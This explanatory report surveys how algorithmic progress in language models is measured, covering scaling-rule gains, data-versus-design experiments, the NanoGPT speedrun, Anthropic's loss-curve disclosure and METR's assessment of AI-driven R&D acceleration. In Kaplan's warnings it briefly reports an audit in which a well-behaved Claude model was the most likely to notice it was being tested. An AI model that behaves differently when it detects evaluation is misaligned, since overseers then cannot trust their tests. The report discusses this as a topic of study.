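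For each compute budget, they calculated the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's rule. They then calculated how much compute a model with the best split would need to reach that loss. The ratio between the two budgets is the gain. Their equations give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under Kaplan's rule | Gain from the better split |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 67 | 1.1 |
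| 10¹⁹ | 23 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.1 | 18 |

The Chinchilla result is usually summarized as training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's rule gives nearly the same ratio at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching to Chinchilla's rule gains almost nothing at that scale. As compute grows, Kaplan's rule recommends increasingly large models trained on too little text. At 10²² FLOP, the data term (the part of the loss due to limited training data) makes up over four fifths of the loss above the irreducible level under Kaplan's rule. Most of the compute goes into extra parameters that barely reduce the loss, and this waste grows with scale.

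These gains are larger than the gains of at most a factor of 4 that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same change. They may be too large, since the calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly, and Gopher's developers didn't. Gopher's size and compute imply about 1.25 tokens per parameter, while the rule recommends about 0.15 for that budget. In the same formula, correcting Gopher's actual split gives a gain of a factor of about 3.6, compared with about 14 for correcting the split that the rule recommends.

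### Reconstructing the gain from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM by 2023. They took a typical amount of compute for each year from Epoch AI's trend for notable models. In the newest version of the paper, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. Moving from LSTMs to transformers that follow Kaplan's rule contributes a factor of 352, and switching to the Chinchilla rule contributes a factor of 3.7.

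These two contribute 2.55 and 0.57 of the total 3.53 orders of magnitude, or 88 per cent together. A 1.3-fold gain from the transformer refinements and a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models would account for the remaining factor of about 2.6. Mixture-of-experts models save compute by passing each token through only some of their parameters. The team took the twofold figure from earlier papers because such models are hard to test at a small scale.

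The reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over eleven years, while the extrapolated gain is 22,000-fold, about 6.5 times as large. Measured in orders of magnitude, the reconstruction explains about four fifths of the extrapolated gain. The yearly gain is 2.1-fold in the reconstruction and 2.5-fold in the extrapolation.

If this is roughly right, rapid measured progress didn't require a steady supply of new ideas. Developers found a few very good ones, which saved more compute each year because training runs kept growing. This may be partly because developers were scaling up compute and so developed methods suited to large scales, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests.

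The total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers reaches its reported size only at about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI's newsletter essay calls extrapolating over five orders of magnitude heroic, and points out that the relationship between the gain and scale could change at larger scales.

The team tested how much the extrapolation depends on the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. They made this difference 25 per cent smaller or larger while holding the LSTM–transformer gap at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they held the coefficients fixed instead of the gap, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. This second test is too harsh because it also changes the predicted losses at scales where the team has measurements. The total depends much less on the assumed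 irreducible loss.

The statistical intervals for the exponents are no wider than ±0.001, but they only describe how well the curves fit these particular runs and don't account for the possibility that someone could train a better LSTM. The total has already changed considerably between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, whose conference abstract gives 6,930-fold. The ranking of the innovations is more robust, as the transformer and the Chinchilla rule supply most of the gain in all of the team's sensitivity tests.

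That ranking covers only the innovations in the reconstruction. The team didn't test different training data, and better data may explain part of the missing factor of 6.5. They didn't test post-training either. That omission matters little for a comparison with Ho and colleagues, who also measured only pre-training, but it means the 88 per cent can't be applied to progress since reasoning models appeared.

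### How the reference algorithm changes the measured rate

When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method a researcher compares against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same algorithms, each trained with more compute than the last.

Efficiency measured against LSTMs grows quickly. The reconstruction treats the later refinements as a constant factor, so the growth comes from the exponents of the LSTM and the retro transformer. The gain rises with compute C as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. If compute follows the trend for notable models and grows 4.2-fold a year, the gain grows about 1.6-fold a year (4.2^0.33). The paper's figure is 63 per cent growth a year.

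Measured against dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, the same models show no growth at all. The team assumes that the mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 2 at every scale. If the first model in the series has a gain of 500 over an LSTM, the gains over four years would look like this:

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|
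| 1 | 500 | 2 |
| 2 | 815 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,330 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,170 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. An LSTM would need 2,170 times as much compute to match the fourth model, even though no new algorithm was invented between the first model and the fourth. Developers who already use transformers don't benefit as LSTMs fall further behind. A researcher who compares new models with an old reference could therefore keep measuring rapid algorithmic progress even if algorithmic research had stopped.

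With Kaplan-style transformers as the reference, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress isn't constant, because the gain from splitting compute better between model size and training data is a factor close to 1 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and rises increasingly steeply with more compute.

The zero in this example depends on the constant factor of 2, which is doubtful. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports experiments with over 300 models and a mixture-of-experts model of 17.5 billion parameters that was more than 7 times as efficient as its dense equivalent. An essay from the research organisation Forethought, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites this result and another study's estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the advantage keeps growing with compute. Efficiency measured against dense transformers would then grow too, though not necessarily at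 63 per cent a year. The reconstruction would also give mixture-of-experts too little credit, and even more of the total would depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that newer mixture-of-experts designs may be scale-dependent, but these designs came after the period they study.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a few months before the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but has little effect or even hurts performance at low compute.

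They first estimated gains from published results. The innovations they class as compute-dependent include the transformer, with a 20- to 50-fold gain, and mixture-of-experts, with a 7- to 11-fold gain. The compute-independent ones include rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, each with a gain of about 1.7-fold. The biggest advances therefore depend on scale, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues. But the estimates are crude. The transformer's upper figure of 50 comes from comparing one transformer with an ensemble of older models working together. The upper figure of 11 for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways.

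Sanderson and colleagues then trained small models similar to GPT-2 in two sizes, for 50,000 steps each. They added one innovation at a time to a basic model and measured how many steps it saved:

| Added to the basic model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
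| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention looks at only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention stores less information about each token. Both made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that both methods are compute-dependent.

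The results support the classification only weakly. The two model sizes differ by a factor of only about two, and neither supposedly compute-dependent innovation shows a gain at either size. The supposedly compute-independent innovations should give similar gains at both sizes, but their combined gain falls by almost half, from 3.48 at the smaller size to 1.80 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, these innovations would contribute little to large models.

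One entry also conflicts with the paper's own definition of gain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, lower than the basic model's 3.54, so its gain should be at least 1, but the paper gives 0.96.

Some of these innovations have benefits that don't show up in a count of training FLOP. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes by moving data around the chip more efficiently, though it saves almost no arithmetic. Multi-query attention mainly speeds up models after they are trained. In the paper that introduced it, the part of the model that generates text ran about 12 times as fast.

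In these experiments, the combined gain is close to the product of the separate gains. For the smaller model, the product is 3.65 (1.84 × 1.87 × 1.06) and the measured gain is 3.48. For the larger one, the product is 1.92 and the measured gain is 1.80. Gundlach and colleagues' result may differ because they removed innovations from a modern model, while Sanderson and colleagues added them to a basic one. If two components depend on each other, removing one overstates its value, while adding one alone understates it. But the two teams also tested different innovations, so comparing their results can't show whether the method explains the difference.

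Both teams tested rotary encoding, and their results show how much a measured gain depends on the set-up. Sanderson and colleagues measured a gain of 1.87 in their smaller model and 1.35 in their larger one. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.44 in a model much smaller than either, and they expect the figure to vary with the length of the text. An earlier study they cite found 1.1 to 1.3.

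## Experiments that separate better data from better model design

Gundlach and colleagues trained all the models in their retraining experiments on the same text, so their results reflect only changes in model design and training procedure. Most other estimates compare published models, which combine a design with a dataset that outsiders often can't inspect, so they include gains from better data in algorithmic progress.

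The distinction between better data and better model design matters for forecasts. A developer can copy a published design more easily than it can obtain a rival's private dataset, and the supply of web text to filter is limited.

### Why loss can't rank training datasets

Loss is a good way to compare two designs trained on the same data. If the training data differ, a lower loss may only mean that one model's training text is more like the test text. For example, a model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts badly.

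Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of the same web data. They fitted a scaling law to each version and, for each of about 20 kinds of test text, ranked the versions by each of the law's constants. For the 14 versions made by filtering, the rankings from different test texts agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.46, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Agreement was higher, at 0.54 to 0.91, for the versions that included text rewritten by a language model.

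The choice of test text can also change a measured efficiency gain several-fold. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, a company that builds coding models, compared its training recipe with that of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gain was 21-fold on mathematics papers, 48-fold on private code and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems.

Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by testing whether a model can answer questions. But a dataset can resemble a benchmark too, so benchmark scores aren't a neutral measure of data quality either.

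### Seven designs crossed with seven datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 varied data and model design separately. The researchers chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer and training settings. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier filtered for usefulness.

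The researchers trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. To see how performance rises with compute, they also trained selected combinations at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. Every model used the same tokenizer and context length. At each budget, they looked for the best division of compute between model size and training text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

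Each gain is the compute budget given to the older recipe or dataset divided by the smallest budget at which the newer one matched its score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12-fold for data and 3.7-fold for model design, so data supplied about two thirds of the total in orders of magnitude. *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* (Idahl) cites somewhat smaller gains from other work, of 6- to 9-fold, for curation, filtering and synthetic data.

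The researchers conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and one for the dataset accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores among the 49 combinations. The remaining 12 per cent includes noise and any effect of particular recipes suiting particular datasets.

The gains from data and design look less independent when measured in compute. If they were fully independent, replacing both the dataset and the design should give a gain of about 44-fold (12 × 3.7). The researchers' joint estimate is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. This suggests that a developer who already had the 2025 data would gain much less than 3.7-fold from the 2025 design.

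How datasets rank also depends on the benchmarks used. The Pile, a dataset that mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers explain that much of this material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

### Whether the result holds for large models

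The largest budget in the experiment is about 50 million times smaller than those of the largest known training runs. The researchers give two reasons why data quality may matter less at the frontier. A small model has little capacity, so learning from bad text leaves less room for good text, while a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a developer with a large budget would have to repeat many times.

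Experiments support the first reason, but it may not apply to models of today's size. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped the smallest models. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Some even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

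The compute needed to reach that point rises with the amount of text available. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that training on unfiltered text would beat using a standard filter only at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest pre-training run they cite. Filtering should therefore still help at current scales.

The evidence on repetition is also mixed. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, on German text, several passes over a small, high-quality dataset beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. Performance was still improving after seven passes, but the researchers worry about dozens of passes.

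Data still makes a large difference in models trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the largest in the September experiment. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, cites an Nvidia comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Switching from FineWeb-Edu, which is already carefully filtered, to Nvidia's own dataset raised the average benchmark score by 7 points. At the same scale, Allen-Zhu tested adding small layers that pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. This design change raised a similar average by 0.8 points and reduced the training text needed for a given MMLU score by about 30 per cent, a gain of roughly 1.4-fold.

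Small experiments can also miss design improvements. Allen-Zhu had found that the benefit of these layers was mostly too small to distinguish from chance in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Even those runs used almost 80 times as much compute as the largest in the September experiment. Ardalani and colleagues find that the ranking of datasets changes with scale too, so neither the 12-fold nor the 3.7-fold gain is safe to extrapolate.

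More fundamentally, the researchers caution that much work on model design is meant to make larger training runs possible, which a test at a fixed small budget can't measure. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) gives several examples. In large models, the numbers inside the attention mechanism can grow until training becomes unstable. Normalising them prevents this but barely changes the loss of a small model. Mixture-of-experts designs have allowed developers to build models with about 10 trillion parameters, while the largest dense models have hundreds of billions.

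Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of design changes that keep larger models stable. If an old design becomes unstable above a certain size, it may never match the new one however much compute is added, in which case the gain has no finite value. Below that size, the same change may appear worthless.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that holds data constant and lets contestants change almost everything else. Since 2024, contestants have competed to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a web dataset as fast as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model may use up to about 124 million parameters per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants publish the code and training logs for every new record.

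In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates from these records that efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. He treats the contest's starting point as typical of GPT-2 in 2019 and spreads the total gain of roughly 30-fold over the seven years to 2026. Contestants achieved that gain in about two years, a rate of more than fivefold a year. The 1.6-fold rate makes sense if they mostly used ideas that other researchers had developed since 2019, but the estimate depends heavily on this assumption.

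Almost all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that other improvements, such as using the chips more fully, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. But the contest began with software that was already well optimised, so he also looked at the years before it. Training the largest GPT-2 cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replicated it for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware and fewer operations account for all but about a factor of two of that saving, though the inputs are so uncertain that the real remainder could be negligible or several times larger.

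Contestants also tune their methods to one model size, one dataset and one target, so some of their tricks may be useless elsewhere. The gains are slightly larger in the smaller models, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has noted that some of the innovations probably won't scale. Magic also found that many changes that help tiny models don't help big ones. For 2019 to 2023, the contest results imply a 6.8-fold gain, while the innovations in Gundlach's earlier ablation study imply a 2.9-fold gain. Gundlach suspects the contest overstates progress, but also that his earlier study missed some innovations.

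Gundlach estimates the contribution of data from Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. Trained on FineWeb-Edu, the replications matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage. The largest model needed under 30 billion tokens and the smallest under 10 billion, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the originals. That would be a 3- to 4-fold gain for the largest model and about a 10-fold gain for the smallest. Including the 10-fold gain raises total progress to about 300-fold, or 2.2-fold a year.

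But OpenAI had probably reached 100 billion tokens by repeating a much smaller dataset about ten times, and it had not divided compute well between model size and training text. It could have avoided much of this waste with more text of the same quality and a better training plan. Gundlach therefore argues that how developers use data matters as much as its quality, and guesses that better quality alone gave a 2- to 4-fold gain.

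Repeated training data is unlikely to explain the 12-fold gain in the September experiment. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. The choice of benchmarks more likely explains the difference, since filters that favour educational text may help more with exam-style questions than with other tasks.

### Millidge's case that most progress is data progress

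Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, argues that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho describes Millidge's argument as the best one for that position. Developers used to train mostly on unprocessed web text, but they now use filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. They also pay heavily for this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

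Comparisons of model designs support the same conclusion. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same basic architecture as Llama 2, which Meta released about two years earlier, but performs far better. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on much more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. A model trained this way may be worse at predicting the text of obscure web pages, but few people test for that.

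The best reply is that Ho and colleagues' older 22,000-fold extrapolation comes from perplexity on standard texts, which data aimed at exam questions should do little to improve. The ablation study's reconstruction accounts for most of the extrapolated gain, measured in orders of magnitude, without any improvement in data. The unexplained part doesn't measure the effect of data either. Fogelson, a co-author of the ablation study, says the team doesn't claim that data must account for it.

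This reply is strong for pre-training up to 2023 but much weaker for benchmark scores since then, which are Millidge's main concern. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than innovations that depend on scale. Ho still doubts that data can explain the fastest estimates, because some studies found very high rates even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

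The categories of data and algorithms can also overlap. A commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that better algorithms produce better synthetic data. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned from games it played against itself, and most people would call that an algorithmic advance. Similarly, a collection of problems for reinforcement learning is little use to a developer who doesn't know how to train on them. When neither improvement works without the other, there is no unique way to divide the credit.

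### Byrnes's breakdown of the headline rates

In that essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that similar headline rates describe different things. He separates five kinds of progress:

- improvements to the core learning method, such as the transformer and better optimizers
- methods that let models handle longer texts
- software tuned to particular hardware
- better data
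- new abilities, such as step-by-step reasoning, that are hard to express as efficiency

Byrnes credits the transformer and the Chinchilla rule with large gains in the core method, but thinks all other improvements to it since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30 per cent a year. He attributes most of Epoch AI's 8-month doubling time to the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs as training runs got larger. A commenter replies that the data behind that estimate include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If methods had stopped improving, later models would have done no better than earlier ones of the same size, and the regression should have shown no progress. This is a good objection in principle, though the commenter accepts that the data are very noisy.

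Byrnes is also sceptical of a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that communication between them lowers the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 per cent. If its engineers then restore the share to 60 per cent, the company might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who counts the extra computing has already included it. Commenters reply that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. Byrnes accepts this but still thinks that Amodei's remarks imply a total of at least 3,000-fold.

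Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at 1/600 of the original cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a 6-fold reduction, better learning methods for 5-fold, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. These factors are guesses that multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

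The three attempts to separate data from design give quite different splits. The last column shows data's share, measured in orders of magnitude and excluding hardware and hardware-specific software.

| Estimate | Gain from data | Gain from design and training methods | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 experiment | 12 | 3.7 | 66% |
| Gundlach, speedrun and GPT-2 replications | about 10 | about 30 | 40% |
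| Byrnes, nanochat | 8 | 5 | 56% |

Gundlach's figure for data includes the benefit of using data better. If that benefit were counted under training methods instead, leaving a 2- to 4-fold gain from data quality, data's share would fall to between 12 and 24 per cent.

The most detailed reply to Byrnes lists techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the ablation study didn't test. The commenter estimates that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a twofold gain by itself. Byrnes originally estimated the gain from all improvements beyond the transformer and Chinchilla at 3- to 5-fold, and he raised this to 10-fold in response to such comments.

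The same commenter argues that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute to match the HellaSwag scores of two families of open models from 2023. None of the models' developers used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks, so the commenter credits DeepMind's unpublished methods. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and deciding between them would require training one of the open designs on DeepMind's data.

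## What AI companies and outside assessors report

AI companies know how much compute each model took, what text it learned from, and how well their unreleased models perform, while outsiders have to guess. Companies can also retrain an old method to see how much compute a new one saves. DeepMind, for example, could settle the argument over Gopher, since it has the data and could train another design on it. Companies rarely publish any of this because it would help their rivals, so outsiders have had to rely on informal figures, such as Amodei's 2025 guess of a roughly 4-fold efficiency gain per year.

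### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he also proposed using them to slow AI development. Companies would adopt common limits on loss, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

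*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the piece in detail. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

Kaplan's remark is about the share of progress that comes from algorithms, while Amodei's guess is about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. If efficiency improves 4-fold a year and training compute grows 5-fold, algorithms supply 46 per cent of the growth in effective compute, so they do not dominate. If a company's training runs only double in size each year, the same 4-fold gain supplies 67 per cent. Kaplan could therefore be right about Anthropic even if efficiency is improving no faster than Amodei guessed.

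The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, commented on backslashN's post that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks the models below that threshold probably include several versions of Opus, the next tier down.

Anthropic has a stake in how people interpret these figures. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold in their AI laws, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders have no way to check the figures, though Anthropic's interest doesn't make them wrong.

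### How overestimated compute hides efficiency gains

Suppose an old method would need 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a new model. If outsiders believe the new model took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they calculate a twofold efficiency gain. If it really took 10²⁶ FLOP, the gain is eightfold. Overestimating the new model's compute by any factor means underestimating the efficiency gain by the same factor.

An overestimate that grows over time also lowers the measured yearly rate. If public estimates were accurate for models from 2024 but four times too high for models from 2026, a true rate of 6-fold a year would appear as 3-fold.

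The same error would affect the results of Ho and colleagues' benchmark study. Overstating a model's compute fourfold would lower its apparent algorithmic quality by 0.23 units (0.168 × ln 4, using their central estimate of the effect of compute). Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic quality rises by 0.30 units a year, so the model's methods would seem about nine months older than they are.

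A fourfold error is plausible. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but his revised calculation starts from a quarter of that. Part of the correction comes from the number format. He had assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which older chips perform twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but he now thinks Anthropic used 16-bit. His hardware estimate therefore only halves, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Assuming the wrong number format can by itself cause a twofold error in estimating a company's FLOP from its chips.

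Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so unrecorded post-training compute can't explain why these models look efficient. Distillation from larger models could still make them look more efficient than they are.

### The loss curve and Kaplan's three warnings

Anthropic's loss curve runs from the first Claude model to three that it had not released by December 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable. Anthropic also published scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心.

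| Model | Date | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
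| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had the same loss as Fable 5. From Mythos Preview to the November model, loss fell by about 0.043 a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Some of this speed-up may come from mixing released and internal models, since released models have usually waited some time before release and internal ones haven't. If the typical wait were two months, the recent rate would be about 0.033 a year, still a clear speed-up.

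OpenAI's curve bends more sharply. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to it and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards.

Neither curve measures algorithmic progress, because a company can lower loss with a better method, with more compute, or by continuing to train an existing model. Nesov suspects that both companies have been doing the last of these. Converting a fall in loss into a compute-equivalent gain requires each model's compute and a scaling curve for the older method. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress internally every few months, and he asks them to publish this kind of data.

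Kaplan gives three warnings about using loss as a limit. The first, a familiar one, is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss, but their AECI scores are more than 10 points apart. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a much lower AECI score (137 against 149), so a limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Similarly, the unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores slightly worse.

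His second warning is that a company under a limit could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for low loss. It might change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on some goal other than predicting the next token. Scores on a capability index would be harder to lower without making the product worse.

The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, those with stronger base models misbehaved less. He calls this preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

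### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic chose what to include in its own disclosure, but METR's staff could examine evidence inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

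The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain how to interpret it.

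The main public evidence is AECI. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

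Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding newer, unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. This is the clearest case of company data revealing something that public data can't, although the problem of mixing internal and released models could arise here too.

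When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. If so, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than total growth did. Suppose effective compute used to grow by one order of magnitude a year, half from training compute and half from algorithms. If total growth doubles to two orders of magnitude and training compute still supplies half an order of magnitude, algorithms have to supply the other one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two thirds of the original growth,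 they would need to speed up 2.5-fold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the same range of 2.5 to 3.

In the first of these examples, the yearly efficiency gain rises from about 3-fold to about 32-fold. The higher figure is near the top of the range that Ho considers plausible for the field, which is a reason for some caution. The calculation assumes that a one-point gain on AECI always requires the same increase in effective compute. If it now requires a smaller increase, for instance because reinforcement learning is especially good at the kind of task in the index, efficiency has improved by less than calculated.

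METR guesses that AI itself accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore can't check the 80 per cent estimate, though they can roughly check the 1.9 figure against published scores.

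### How much credit belongs to experiment compute

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated and disputes the 80 per cent. METR's confidence about compute concerns training runs, but experiment compute may have grown quickly as well. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. If experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55. If the company also gives them K times as much compute, the factor is K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K. With K = 4, progress speeds up 2.1-fold without the extra compute and 4-fold with it.

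Measured in logarithms, AI accounts for 55 per cent of this joint gain and compute for 45 per cent. If METR's 80 per cent is really the joint gain, AI alone accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration (0.55 × 80), compute for 36 per cent, and other causes for 20 per cent. Tadepalli uses this calculation to put AI's share below half.

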